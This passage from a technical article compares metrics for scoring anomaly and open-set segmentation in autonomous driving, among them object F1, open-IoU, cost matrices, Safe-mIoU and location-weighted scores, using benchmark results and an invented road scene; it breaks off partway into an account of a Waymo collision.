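The benchmark averages the object F1 over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75. This mean is usually much lower than the pixel F1. On RoadAnomaly21, the entropy-maximization detector reached a pixel F1 of 77% at its best threshold, but its mean object F1 was 34.5%. Even at the most lenient τ, it missed 85 of 262 objects and produced 413 false regions.

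A weakness of object F1 is that it counts every false region equally, whatever its size or location. Suppose threshold B outlines the crate perfectly and misses the brick. If all 19,600 false alarms form one region away from the crate, F1 is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%. If they form 50 specks, F1 is below 4%. Yet the specks might well be better for the car, particularly if the one large region lies across its lane. At the stricter values of τ, F1 also counts a half-outlined obstacle as a miss, although half an outline may be enough to make the car brake.

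### How the scores disagree

The survey by Shoeb and colleagues reports both pixel and object scores, and on both of its test sets the top-ranked method depends on which score is used. All figures below are percentages.

| Test set and method | AP | FPR95 | Mean sIoU | Mean PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD | 85.07 | 4.46 | 30.18 | 78.47 | 44.41 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR | 83.70 | 100.00 | 49.70 | 95.90 | 72.60 |
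| LostAndFound-NoKnown, RbA | 79.25 | 22.57 | 45.56 | 68.90 | 59.31 |
| Obstacle track, RbA | 95.12 | 0.08 | 53.34 | 59.08 | 57.44 |
| Obstacle track, UNO | 93.19 | 0.16 | 70.97 | 72.17 | 77.65 |
| Obstacle track, LR | 92.00 | 0.20 | 62.90 | 81.90 | 78.40 |

On RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, RbA has the best AP but trails LR by 21 points on F1. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD is slightly ahead of LR on AP but 28 points behind on F1. Strangely, LR has both the best F1 and an FPR95 of 100, the worst possible value, in the same row.

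LR, introduced in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024), uses SAM, the predecessor of SAM 2, to cut the image into segments. It compares each segment with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, and labels it an obstacle if it resembles the obstacles more. Because LR classifies whole segments, its detections are coherent and nearly all of them are right. But SAM finds segments by probing the image at a regular grid of points, and a small object can fall between them. LR then treats the object as road by default. More than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound-NoKnown never become segments, so no threshold finds 95% of them without marking the whole image as obstacle.

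The 2024 paper prints a dash in place of this FPR95 and says that the metric fails. Arguably, the metric works, because it reveals obstacles that LR can't detect at any threshold, which the F1 of 72.60 doesn't show. However, someone who relied on FPR95 alone would reject LR, even though its alarms are the most trustworthy in the table.

PixOOD's lead on AP also depends on which methods are compared. The survey's table omits NFlowJS, a detector trained on generated outliers, which the 2024 paper lists with an AP of 89.28%, an FPR95 of 0.65% and an F1 of 61.75% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

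### Where the object scores get their threshold

A benchmark can't count objects until it has turned anomaly scores into a yes-or-no mask, and every method produces scores on its own scale. By default, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* picks the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on the test labels themselves:

δ* = argmax_δ 2 · precision(δ) · recall(δ) / (precision(δ) + recall(δ))

In the invented scene, A has a pixel F1 of 47% and B has 16%, so the benchmark would select A of these two. This is a sensible way to compare methods because teams don't have to calibrate their scores and each detector can run near its best. Teams may also submit their own masks instead.

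A deployed system has no labels for the road ahead, so it can't find δ*. The default object scores therefore describe a detector with a threshold tuned on the test labels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this also hides how sensitive some detectors are to the threshold. If the useful range of thresholds is narrow, a small error in setting it can ruin the result, and neither AP nor F1 at δ* shows this. The best pixel F1 also doesn't guarantee the best object F1. A later section covers how to choose a threshold without test labels.

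The steps that turn anomaly scores into a final mask can affect results more than the scores themselves. Varghese and colleagues fix their threshold at 0.5 in advance, since most of their scores lie close to 0 or 1. On Street Obstacle Sequences, a video dataset with 1,129 labelled frames, their pixel AP is 93.34%, but their mean object F1 is 2.9% before any clean-up. Deleting regions smaller than 200 pixels raises F1 to 23.0%, and deleting regions at nearly the same depth as the surrounding road, such as manhole covers, raises it to 33.7%. Neither deletion changes the pixel scores. On LostAndFound, the same clean-up changed F1 by less than one point, so its value depends heavily on the images.

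Something similar probably explains why the two papers by Shoeb's groups report different object F1 scores for the detector UEM on the obstacle track. The 2024 paper gives 67.2% and the 2025 survey gives 43.3%, although both list the same AP (94.4%) and FPR95 (0.10%). Neither paper explains the gap, but a different threshold or clean-up step would produce one like it.

### The 2026 scores

According to the 2025 survey, the existing benchmarks have saturated. The newest pixel scores mostly support this, but the object scores don't. The table gives the highest scores from the comparisons discussed here, so a leaderboard may list higher ones.

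| Test set | Highest AP | FPR95 of that method | Highest mean object F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obstacle track | 95.5% (SAFe) | 0.04% | 78.4% (LR) |
| Anomaly track | 96.3% (UNO) | 2.0% | 48.7% (VL-Anomaly) |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 89.3% (NFlowJS) | 0.65% | 72.6% (LR) |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 99.6% (SAFe) | 0.004% | – |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 89.1% (UNO with SAM 3) | 1.1% | – |

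SAFe's results and both UNO results come from Delić and colleagues. VL-Anomaly comes from He and colleagues, who also report an F1 of 70.1% on the obstacle track. Scores on Fishyscapes Static, which uses pasted objects, have practically no room to improve, and pixel-level scores on the two *SegmentMeIfYouCan* tracks have little. SAFe leads RbA by less than half a point of AP on the obstacle track, which contains 388 objects in 8 scenes, so a few large objects could reverse the order.

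There is more room for improvement on both Lost & Found sets, and a great deal at object level. On the obstacle images, SAFe has a pixel AP of 95.5%, but its AP on OoDIS, which scores the outline of each separate object, is 41.7%, or 66.7% if an overlap of half counts as a match. ISSU is also far from solved. Over the whole image in its video set, the best AP in the comparison was SAFe's 54.2%, even with training images from India.

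None of these scores measures speed. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres in that time.

### Which score answers which question

For an approval decision, the most useful number may be how many whole objects the system missed at the threshold the vehicle will use, reported with their sizes and distances. Papers rarely make this their headline result. The choice of other scores depends on the question being asked.

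| Question | Score | What to read with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the anomaly score separate unknown from known pixels at all? | ROC area | AP, if unknown pixels are rare |
| How reliable are the marks, averaged over thresholds? | AP | The share of unknown pixels in the test set |
| What does finding 95% of unknown pixels cost in false alarms? | FPR95 | The same rate at 90%, and any objects that no threshold finds |
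| How much can the system find within a fixed allowance of false alarms? | TPR at 5% FPR | Precision at that setting, and a smaller allowance |
| How completely does the system outline each unknown object? | Mean sIoU | The number of objects with no overlap at all |
| How much of each marked region is really unknown? | Mean PPV | Mean sIoU, in case the system marks very little |
| How does the system do if every object counts equally? | Mean object F1 | The source of the threshold, and every clean-up step |

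## Scoring known and unknown classes together

Detection scores treat all known classes as one, and mIoU ignores unknown objects. Developers often report a detection score alongside mIoU, but the two numbers don't show how good the final output is, because the anomaly score has replaced some of its known-class labels with "unknown". The harm depends on which labels were replaced.

At threshold A in the invented scene, 980 correctly labelled pixels lose their label. Suppose the scene includes pedestrians who cover 900 pixels, all labelled correctly. If the 980 losses are spread at random, about 9 fall on pedestrians. If they cluster, every pedestrian could vanish from the output. The false positive rate is 2% in both cases, because it counts all 1,960 false alarms wherever they fall, including the 980 that remove wrong labels. The mIoU is also the same in both cases if developers compute it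 before the override.

*Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* ignored unknown pixels when measuring known-class accuracy on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street images. Its network with an added outlier detector reached an mIoU of 66.9%, slightly above the 65.0% of a version without one, and the paper concluded that its open-set models performed about as well as closed-set ones. In *DenseHybrid*, Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) later scored the combined output of such a network. They list its closed-set mIoU as 66.6%, but its score fell to 43.6% when the outlier detector's errors were also counted.

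### Adding a row and a column

The score they used is open-IoU, which comes from the confusion matrix, a table that counts pixels by true class and by label. Let *n_ij* be the number of pixels of class *i* that the system labels *j*. With *K* known classes, the ordinary IoU of class *k* is

IoU_k = n_kk / (n_kk + Σ_{i≠k} n_ik + Σ_{j≠k} n_kj)

The first sum counts the false positives of class *k* and the second its false negatives. Both run over the *K* known classes.

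A system that can answer "unknown" needs an extra column for the pixels it marks that way, and the test needs an extra row for the pixels that really are unknown. Open-IoU is the same formula with both sums running to *K* + 1, which adds two terms to the denominator:

- *n_{K+1,k}*, the unknown pixels that the system labels *k*. These missed unknowns become false positives of class *k*.
- *n_{k,K+1}*, the pixels of class *k* that the system marks "unknown". These false alarms become false negatives of class *k*.

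The mean, open-mIoU, covers only the *K* known classes. Grcić and colleagues left out the unknown class so that a perfect detector would score exactly the closed-set mIoU, and any shortfall would measure the detector's errors. If the unknown class were included, then with 19 known classes and a closed-set mIoU of 80%, a perfect detector would add a twentieth class at 100% and raise the mean to 81%.

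In the invented scene, 60,000 of the known pixels are road. Without rejection, the model labels 58,500 of them correctly and mislabels 1,500 pixels of other known classes as road.

| Road class in the invented scene | True positives | False negatives | False positives | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed-set, no rejection | 58,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 95.1% |
| Open-set, no rejection | 58,500 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 93.3% |
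| Open-set, threshold B | 48,500 | 11,500 | 760 | 79.8% |

The second row adds the 1,200 cargo pixels that the model labels as road, so the denominator grows from 61,500 to 62,700. At threshold B, the system finds nearly all of the cargo and removes many other false road pixels, leaving 760 false road pixels in total. But it marks 10,000 correctly labelled road pixels "unknown", and the score becomes 48,500/60,760.

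Open-IoU is fairly lenient towards false alarms that remove a wrong label. If the model labels a car pixel as road, that pixel is a false negative for car and a false positive for road. Marking it "unknown" removes the false positive but not the false negative. This seems fair, since a blank is usually better than a wrong label, but it means the difference between mIoU and open-mIoU isn't quite the exact measure of detector errors that Grcić and Šegvić describe. If none of threshold B's false alarms fell on road pixels, road would have an open-IoU of 58,500/60,760, or 96.3%, which is higher than its closed-set IoU.

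### The gap on StreetHazards

Open-IoU requires test images with labels for both the known classes and the unknown objects. In 2022, Grcić and colleagues knew of only one suitable dataset, StreetHazards, rendered in the CARLA driving simulator. It has 12 known classes, and its 1,500 test images also contain inserted objects from outside these classes, which cover about 1% of the pixels.

The test images come from two simulated towns. Grcić and colleagues chose the threshold that detects 95% of the unknown pixels in one town and used it to compute open-mIoU in the other. They swapped the towns and averaged the two results, weighting each by its number of images. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) used the same procedure for a network that classifies whole regions. Figures in the table are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

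| Method on StreetHazards | AP | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-mIoU | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 7.5 | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |
| MaxLogit | 11.6 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 14.6 | 17.7 | 61.7 | 43.8 | 17.9 |
| Outlier head | 19.7 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Outlier head × softmax | 18.8 | 30.9 | 66.6 | 43.6 | 23.0 |
| DenseHybrid | 30.2 | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 17.2 |
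| Mask2Anomaly | 58.1 | 14.9 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 12.5 |

The two outlier-head rows show how misleading separate scores can be. An outlier head is a small extra output trained to recognise unknown pixels. Used alone, it has a slightly better AP than when developers multiply its score by one minus the softmax confidence, and the closed-set mIoU is identical. Anyone choosing by those two metrics would use the head alone, which is almost 10 percentage points worse on open-mIoU. Choosing by FPR95 would have led to the better version, since the multiplication nearly halves the false alarms at 95% detection. It helps because a pixel then gets a high score only when softmax confidence is low and the outlier head's score is high. At borders between classes, softmax confidence is low, but the outlier head's score is usually low too.

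Grcić's *Hybrid Anomaly Detection for Dense Open-set Recognition* gives a cleaner comparison, with two anomaly scores from the same network and a closed-set mIoU of 63.0% for both. Their ROC areas are close, at 95.5% and 93.1%, but their open-mIoUs are 45.5% and 36.4%. FPR95, at 13.3% and 20.5%, again reflected this gap better than ROC area did.

But FPR95 doesn't fully determine the gap either. Mask2Anomaly falsely flags slightly more known pixels than DenseHybrid at 95% detection, yet its gap is smaller. Perhaps more of its false alarms fall on pixels that were already misclassified, or on large classes, whose scores they lower less. Checking this would require the full confusion matrix.

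The gap is also a poor way to rank systems, and open-mIoU itself matters more for choosing one. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on unrelated images, has a gap 5 percentage points smaller than the outlier head with softmax. Their open-mIoUs are practically the same, and the gap is smaller only because Outlier Exposure started from a worse closed-set model.

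These results are now mainly of historical interest. Laskar and colleagues note that few researchers use StreetHazards because its rendered images look so unlike real ones. The gap also depends heavily on the unknown objects. Grcić and Šegvić ran two tests on COCO photographs with 20 known classes and more than 60 unknown ones. Closed-set models reach more than 90% mIoU in the first test and more than 75% in the second, but the best open-mIoUs were 41.0% and 16.3%. Some unknown classes, such as zebra, resembled known ones, such as horse. The training and test photographs also differed in other ways, so unknown objects don't account for the whole drop.

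### Laser scans and a threshold fixed beforehand

In *DriveOSS* (2026), Yan and colleagues apply open-IoU to laser scans by counting 3D points instead of pixels. Their 52 recorded scenes include night, rain and snow. The unknown objects, such as cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts, lie on or right beside the drivable surface. The team placed some of them there and came across others while driving.

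The protocol is closer to deployment than scoring at a threshold tuned on the test labels. For each method, Yan and colleagues find the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown points in a validation set of 4,278 scans, then apply it unchanged to 3,759 test scans from other places. The models never train on the unknown objects, but a developer must still collect labelled ones for the validation set.

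| Network and anomaly score, DriveOSS test | ROC area | AP | FPR95 | Closed-set mIoU | Open-mIoU | IoU of the unknown class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIDO, own score | 91.7 | 4.4 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 23.0 | 1.07 |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.8 | 3.5 | 45.9 | 29.6 | 8.4 | 0.51 |
| LCPS, entropy | 79.8 | 1.4 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 20.8 | 0.61 |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.9 | 12.6 | 100.0 | 31.1 | 9.6 | 0.32 |

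LIDO has the best open-mIoU, at 23.0%. Its closed-set mIoU was 58.4% on ordinary validation scenes without unknown objects, but 41.0% on the known points of the test scenes, a drop of 17 percentage points caused by differences in place and conditions. Missed unknowns and false alarms account for the other 18 points, from 41.0% to 23.0%. Comparing 58.4% directly with 23.0% would therefore be misleading, because unknown objects cause only about half of the total drop.

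P3Former and LCPS have nearly the same FPR95, and P3Former has a much better ROC area, but its open-mIoU is less than half that of LCPS because the override erased almost all of its vegetation and cars. With P3Former, IoU falls from 83% to 0.1% for vegetation and from 62% to 2% for cars. With LCPS, it falls from 86% to 55% for vegetation and from 61% to 41% for cars. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since Yan and colleagues point out that the validation threshold need not match the one used to compute the test set's FPR95. This is a reason to score the system at the threshold it will use in practice.

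The IoU of the unknown class, in the last column, is low for every method because unknown points are rare and false alarms far outnumber them. It is still worth reporting because correctly marking an unknown object does not directly raise open-mIoU, which can therefore improve while the detection of unknown objects gets worse. For example, when Yan and colleagues added a camera to Mask4Former3D with the RbA score, open-mIoU rose from 9.6% to 11.3%, but the IoU of the unknown class fell from 0.32% to 0.21%.

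### Unreadable pixels are a different problem

An older score, uncertainty-aware IoU, also allows a system to withhold a label, but it deals with known things that are hard to see. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) introduced it for photographs taken in the dark. Annotators first mark the regions of a night image that they can't identify, which the paper calls invalid. They then look at a daytime photograph of the same place and fill in the true classes where they can. A black patch may therefore have two acceptable answers, "sidewalk" and "invalid". For each class, the score is

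UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

True invalids (TI) are pixels of the class that the system leaves unlabeled and that annotators couldn't identify either. False invalids (FI) are pixels that it leaves unlabeled although annotators could identify them. True invalids count the same as correct labels in the score, and false invalids count the same as wrong ones.

This fails for a crate because TI and FI only count pixels that belong to a known class, and a crate has no correct label even in daylight. The paper's evaluation leaves out objects outside the known classes, so a system would get the same score whether it marked the crate "invalid" or called it road.

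Open-IoU has the opposite weakness. It counts every rejected road pixel as an error, even one in a shadow too dark for anyone to identify it. Testers of vehicles that will drive at night may want both scores, or at least a separate count of false alarms in regions that annotators couldn't identify.

### Two weaknesses of open-IoU

A system that never labels a pixel "unknown" has no false alarms, so only missed unknowns lower its open-IoU. In the invented scene, its open-IoU for road is 93.3%, far above the 79.8% at threshold B, even though it labels 1,200 pixels of cargo as free road. With a tenth as much cargo, it would mislabel 120 pixels as road and score 94.9%, almost the closed-set figure. Choosing the threshold by open-IoU alone could therefore switch the detector off.

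*ACDC* (2021), a set of driving images taken in adverse conditions, uses an averaged form of uncertainty-aware IoU. A network with learned confidence scored 52.0%, compared with 53.0% for constant confidence, which never withholds a label.

Grcić and colleagues avoid this by requiring 95% detection before they compute the score. This requirement is easy to overlook in a results table, but it can change the score greatly. On ISSU, Laskar and colleagues measured an open-mIoU of 36.4% for one version of RbA at 95% detection and 66.4% at 5% false alarms. An open-mIoU is therefore not much use for approving a system unless it is reported with its threshold rule and the share of unknown pixels found.

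The formula also does not account for danger. A false road pixel on the verge counts as much as one directly ahead of the car. An error counts more in a small class than in a large one, so the less dangerous of two mistakes can lower the score more. Suppose an image has 60,000 road pixels and 2,000 person pixels, all labelled correctly, and a crate of 100 pixels. If the model labels the crate "person", the IoU of that class falls to 95.2%. If it labels the crate "road", the IoU of road falls only to 99.8%. The first mistake lowers the mean IoU almost 30 times as much as the second, yet a car would probably brake for a "person" and drive into a crate labelled "road". To rank these mistakes sensibly, a score needs weights based on the harm each could cause.

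## Weighting errors by the harm they can cause

A cost matrix puts a price on every kind of mistake. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer the system can give. Like the confusion matrix for open-IoU, it also has a row and a column for "unknown". With three known classes and three invented weights, it looks like this:

| True class | "Road" | "Car" | "Person" | "Unknown" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
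| Road | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Person | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A missed unknown pixel costs 50, a known pixel that keeps a wrong label costs 5, and a false alarm costs 1. To score a system, testers multiply each cost by the number of pixels in that cell of the confusion matrix and add up the results:

total cost = Σ_i Σ_j *n_ij* · *c_ij*

where *n_ij* is the pixel count from the confusion matrix, as before, and *c_ij* is the cost of labelling class *i* as *j*. For the invented scene, the totals are:

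| Cost in the invented scene | No rejection | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed unknowns, at 50 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong labels kept on known pixels, at 5 | 24,500 | 19,600 | 9,800 |
| False alarms, at 1 | 0 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| Total | 124,500 | 61,560 | 34,400 |

Threshold B is now clearly the best of the three, whereas open-IoU for road was highest with no rejection. But a system that marked the entire scene "unknown" would have a total weighted error of 98,000, lower than that of the system without rejection, even though it would be useless for driving. The total therefore has to be read together with coverage.

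The flat penalty of 50 also does not reflect whether the car would stop for the mislabelled cargo. Suppose the penalty for a cargo pixel is 80 if the system labels it road and 5 if it labels it as something the car would avoid. Without rejection the total is still 124,500, because 1,200 of the 2,000 cargo pixels are labelled road. At threshold A the system misses 800 cargo pixels, and the total ranges from 25,560 if none of them are labelled road to 85,560 if all are. For B the range is only 29,900 to 37,400, so A could have a lower total than B after all. A tester needs the whole bottom row of the confusion matrix to find out which total is lower.

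### Choosing labels by expected cost

Developers can also use a cost matrix inside the system, to choose the labels. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen have studied this for known classes. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, take the network's probabilities as they are and pick the label with the lowest expected cost:

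label(*x*) = argmin_k Σ_y *c*(*y*, *k*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *c*(*y*, *k*) is the cost of answering *k* when the truth is *y*. Suppose labelling a person as road costs 100 and labelling road as a person costs 5. The rule then labels a pixel that must be one or the other as person when the probability of a person exceeds 5/105, or about 5%. If all mistakes cost the same, the expected cost of label *k* is proportional to 1 − *p*(*k* | *x*), and the rule picks the most probable class, as segmentation models normally do. Only the ratios between costs matter, since multiplying every cost by the same constant changes no label.

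Chan and colleagues ran a standard network, DeepLabv3+, on the Cityscapes validation images. They sorted the classes into six groups and wrote two deliberately extreme matrices with penalties from 1 to 1,000. The "altruistic" matrix gives the highest penalties for overlooking people, and the "egoistic" one for overlooking static objects such as buildings, which could hurt the passengers. The results below are for person pixels in the part of the image where road is the most common class.

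| Costs | Precision for persons | Recall for persons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% |
| Equal | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% |

All three rows use the same network and probabilities. With the altruistic costs, the network misses almost no person pixels, but more than half of the pixels it labels "person" are something else.

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid choosing the penalties by hand. It sets the penalty for overlooking class *y* at position *z* in the image to 1/*p̂_z*(*y*), where *p̂_z*(*y*) is how often the training images show that class at that position. The network then completely overlooks fewer people, again with lower precision. However, the formula measures rarity rather than harm, so a rare class gets a high penalty even if it couldn't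 hurt anyone.

Neither paper accounts for unknown objects. Rottmann and colleagues list them as a separate kind of failure and leave them for future work. In *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan (2022) also treats rare classes and unknown objects as separate problems with different remedies.

Adding an "unknown" column to the matrix isn't enough to combine them. With costs of 5 for a wrong label and 1 for a rejection, the rule rejects any pixel whose top probability is below 80%. That removes doubtful labels, but the crate from the first section would still be labelled road, because the softmax gave that label 96% confidence. The rule also needs the probability *u* that the pixel belongs to no known class, so that the expected cost of keeping a label can include 50*u*. The softmax can't supply *u*, and a raw anomaly score is not a probability until someone calibrates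 it. Rottmann and colleagues' formula would also fail here, because unknown objects never occur in the training images. Their cost would therefore be infinite, and the system would reject every pixel with even a tiny *u*.

### Distance in a class tree

Safe-mIoU takes its weights from the way the classes are organised. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, introduced it with 5,000 labelled images of Indian traffic in rain, fog, snow and low light. Their 30 classes form a tree with four levels, in which truck and bus sit on the same branch and sidewalk and motorcycle are far apart. The distance *d* between two classes is half the length of the path between them, which gives 1 for truck and bus and 3 for sidewalk and motorcycle. For a class *c* that matters for safety, the score is

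SafeIoU_c = IoU_c − Σ_{s≠c} (*d*(*c*, *s*) / *n*) · |*G_c* ∩ *P_s*| / |*G_c* ∪ *P_c*|

where *G_c* is the set of pixels that truly belong to class *c*, *P_s* is the set that the model labels *s*, and *n* is the number of levels. For the remaining classes, the sum covers only those pixels that the model gives to a safety-relevant class. Safe-mIoU is the mean over all classes and can range from −1 to 1.

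A network trained on these images had an mIoU of 64%. Its Safe-mIoU was 60% when only vehicles and living things counted as safety-relevant, and 51% when roadside objects were included. For persons in rain, the score fell from 48% to 15%. Bicycles scored −22% because the penalties outweighed the small overlap.

These drops are less informative than they look. The formula only subtracts, so Safe-mIoU can't exceed mIoU, and any network that makes mistakes on safety-relevant classes will score lower on it than on mIoU. Knowing whether Safe-mIoU changes the ranking of competing networks would be more useful, but Shaik and colleagues report it for only one architecture. They also give the distance between person and rider as 2 in one place and 1 in another, so anyone who reuses the metric should recompute the distances from the tree.

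A deeper problem is that tree distance measures similarity in meaning rather than harm, so *d* is the same whether a person is labelled as road or road is labelled as a person. The first mistake does lower the score more per pixel, but only because people cover a smaller area than road.

IDD-AW has no unknown class. The obvious way to add one is as a new branch at the top of the class tree, as far as possible from every other class. A crate labelled "road" would then get the maximum penalty, as it should, but so would a road pixel labelled "unknown". To keep the penalty for false alarms low, testers would have to replace the tree distance with a separate penalty for each direction of error, which amounts to writing a cost matrix.

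### Where the errors are

All the weights so far ignore location. Scattered errors along the skyline are much less dangerous than the same number in one clump on the lane ahead. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, therefore give each image a verdict of safe or unsafe, in three steps:

1. Discard all errors outside a critical region. In their experiment, this region is at the bottom centre of the image and spans 60% of its width and 70% of its height.
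2. Discard errors on the true edge of an object if the wrong label belongs to a class on the other side of that edge. This assumes that the car's planning software keeps a safety margin wide enough to absorb them.
3. Move square windows over the remaining errors. The image is unsafe if, for any window *G* with a side of *k* ≥ *k*_safe pixels, errors(*G*) / *k*² ≥ α.

The minimum size *k*_safe comes from geometry. In Cheng and colleagues' worked example, an object 10 metres tall fills the 1,080 rows of the image from 50 metres away, so one pixel covers about 0.9 cm at that distance. A window 20 pixels wide, the minimum in their experiment, would span about 19 cm.

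Testing only the smallest window isn't enough. Four errors at the corners of a 3 × 3 square fill 4/9 of it, but each 2 × 2 window inside it contains only one. Testing every size would be slow, so the algorithm first rules out windows that are too large. With α = 0.5, for example, 10,000 errors can't fill half of any window wider than 141 pixels. The algorithm then finds the largest number of errors in any window of that width, uses that number to lower the limit, and repeats.

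Cheng and colleagues show two Cityscapes images on which the network labelled 86% and 84% of pixels correctly. The metric rated the 86% result unsafe and the 84% result safe. It can therefore rank results in the opposite order from accuracy, but two chosen images can't show that its ratings match real danger.

The method treats all confusions alike and has no unknown class, but an unknown class is easy to add because missed unknown pixels can be marked on the error map. In the invented scene, suppose the 100 pixels that threshold B misses are a brick of 10 × 10 pixels in the critical region. The brick fills only a quarter of a 20 × 20 window, so the image would pass. With *k*_safe at 14, it would fail. If the 800 pixels missed at threshold A form one block, the image fails with either setting. Choosing *k*_safe therefore means deciding the smallest object the car must not hit. False alarms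 should probably have their own map with a more lenient limit, or a wrongly flagged patch of empty road would count as much as a missed crate.

A fixed region of the image only roughly indicates distance. *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* (Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues, 2021) instead uses each pedestrian's actual position, which is known because the 50 test images are computer-generated. The paper defines three zones ahead of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h: 12.5 metres for emergency braking, 25 metres for normal braking, and 50 metres, which is twice the normal braking distance. The network missed 244 of the 893 pedestrians entirely, but only 15 of those were inside the 50-metre zone and one was inside the 12.5-metre zone.

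This is a large correction to the plain count. However, the car covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, so missing a pedestrian just beyond the zone is harmless only if the network finds them in the next few frames. Brüggemann and colleagues also say the zones are placeholders with no scientific basis yet. They looked only at pedestrians, but testers could count missed unknown objects the same way if they knew each object's distance.

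### A weight for every pixel

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, combine several kinds of weight in one score. They keep the IoU formula but multiply each error by a weight *w*(*i*) for the pixel *i* where it occurs:

IoU_w = Σ TP(*i*) / Σ [TP(*i*) + (FP(*i*) + FN(*i*)) · *w*(*i*)]

The weight is an average of five criteria, each between 0 and 2 before scaling. It rises where many people are nearby, where the network's prediction is uncertain, where the predicted class is unusual for that part of the image, where the object is close to the car, and where the confusion is serious according to a cost matrix. If every *w*(*i*) is 1, the result is the ordinary IoU.

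Weighting barely changed the mean over the whole Cityscapes validation set, from 80.23% to 80.35%. On a small set of hand-picked difficult images, it lowered the mean from 74.12% to 72.33%. Breitenstein and colleagues also replaced part of a person with road in the network's output for one image. The altered output had an mIoU of 60.67% and a weighted score of 56.03%. They attribute the lower score to the missing person, but they don't report the weighted score before the change, so part of the gap may have been there already.

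Two of the five criteria give too little weight to errors on unknown objects. If a network labels a crate as road with 96% confidence, the confidence criterion gives the error almost no weight because the network is so sure. The location criterion gives it no weight because "road" is the usual label for that part of the image. In the group of difficult images with unusual objects, the weighted score rose from 80.12% to 80.46%, presumably partly because Cityscapes leaves most such objects out of the score.

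To add unknown objects, testers could count missed unknowns and false alarms as open-IoU does, add the missing row and column to the cost matrix, and drop those two criteria for unknown pixels. They would also need a much wider range of weights, because no pixel can weigh more than 4 when the criteria are weighted equally. If the 1,200 cargo pixels labelled road in the invented scene weighed 4 and all other errors weighed 1, the system without rejection would score 88% for road and threshold B at most 80%, even though the system without rejection labels most of the cargo as free road. If missed cargo weighed 50, the system without rejection would score 48% and B at least 74%.

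### Where the numbers come from

An error's weight should reflect what happens after it. Engineers usually assess this with a hazard analysis, in which they list the harmful events a fault could cause and judge how severe each would be, how often the situation arises, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Only severity and the chance of prevention belong in the cost matrix, because the pixel counts already include frequency. However, unknown objects appear far more often in test images than in ordinary driving.

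Breitenstein and colleagues base their cost matrix on a medical scale that runs from no injury to critical injury. They add property damage at the low end and death at the high end, then assign each level the average cost of such accidents in dollars. Labelling a pedestrian or cyclist as drivable ground is the most expensive mistake, followed by labelling a car that way. They note that no generally accepted cost matrix exists.

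Published figures differ even for speed and distance, which sound more objective. For a car at 50 km/h, Brüggemann and colleagues use a normal braking distance of 25 metres. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, use 46.5 metres, and Breitenstein and colleagues treat everything within 60 metres as critical. The 60 metres include a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, during which the car travels about 35 metres. That may be fair for a human driver, but a computer should react faster. A pedestrian 40 metres away is therefore within the braking distance in *What Should AI See?* but well beyond the 25 metres that Brüggemann and colleagues use. Brüggemann and colleagues' widest zone, at 50 metres, would still include the pedestrian.

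Changing the weights also doesn't make a detector better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained simple models to warn of trouble in simulated robot runs, using weights based on engineering judgement: 1 for straying off the path, 5 for a near miss and 25 for a collision. An adaptive version raised these weights further at higher speeds, closer to obstacles and with more sensor noise.

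For one type of model, the total cost of missed events fell from 1,940 without the costs to 313 with fixed costs and 82 with adaptive ones, but the false alarm rate rose from 14% to 33% and then to 50%. When Ferzana compared fixed and adaptive costs at the same false alarm rate, the models caught almost the same share of serious events (98.4% and 98.6%). The adaptive costs had mostly made the model more cautious, and lowering the threshold would have done nearly as much. This wasn't a segmentation task, but the same distinction between more caution and better detection applies to an anomaly score.

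A bad weight can cause a crash by itself. On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

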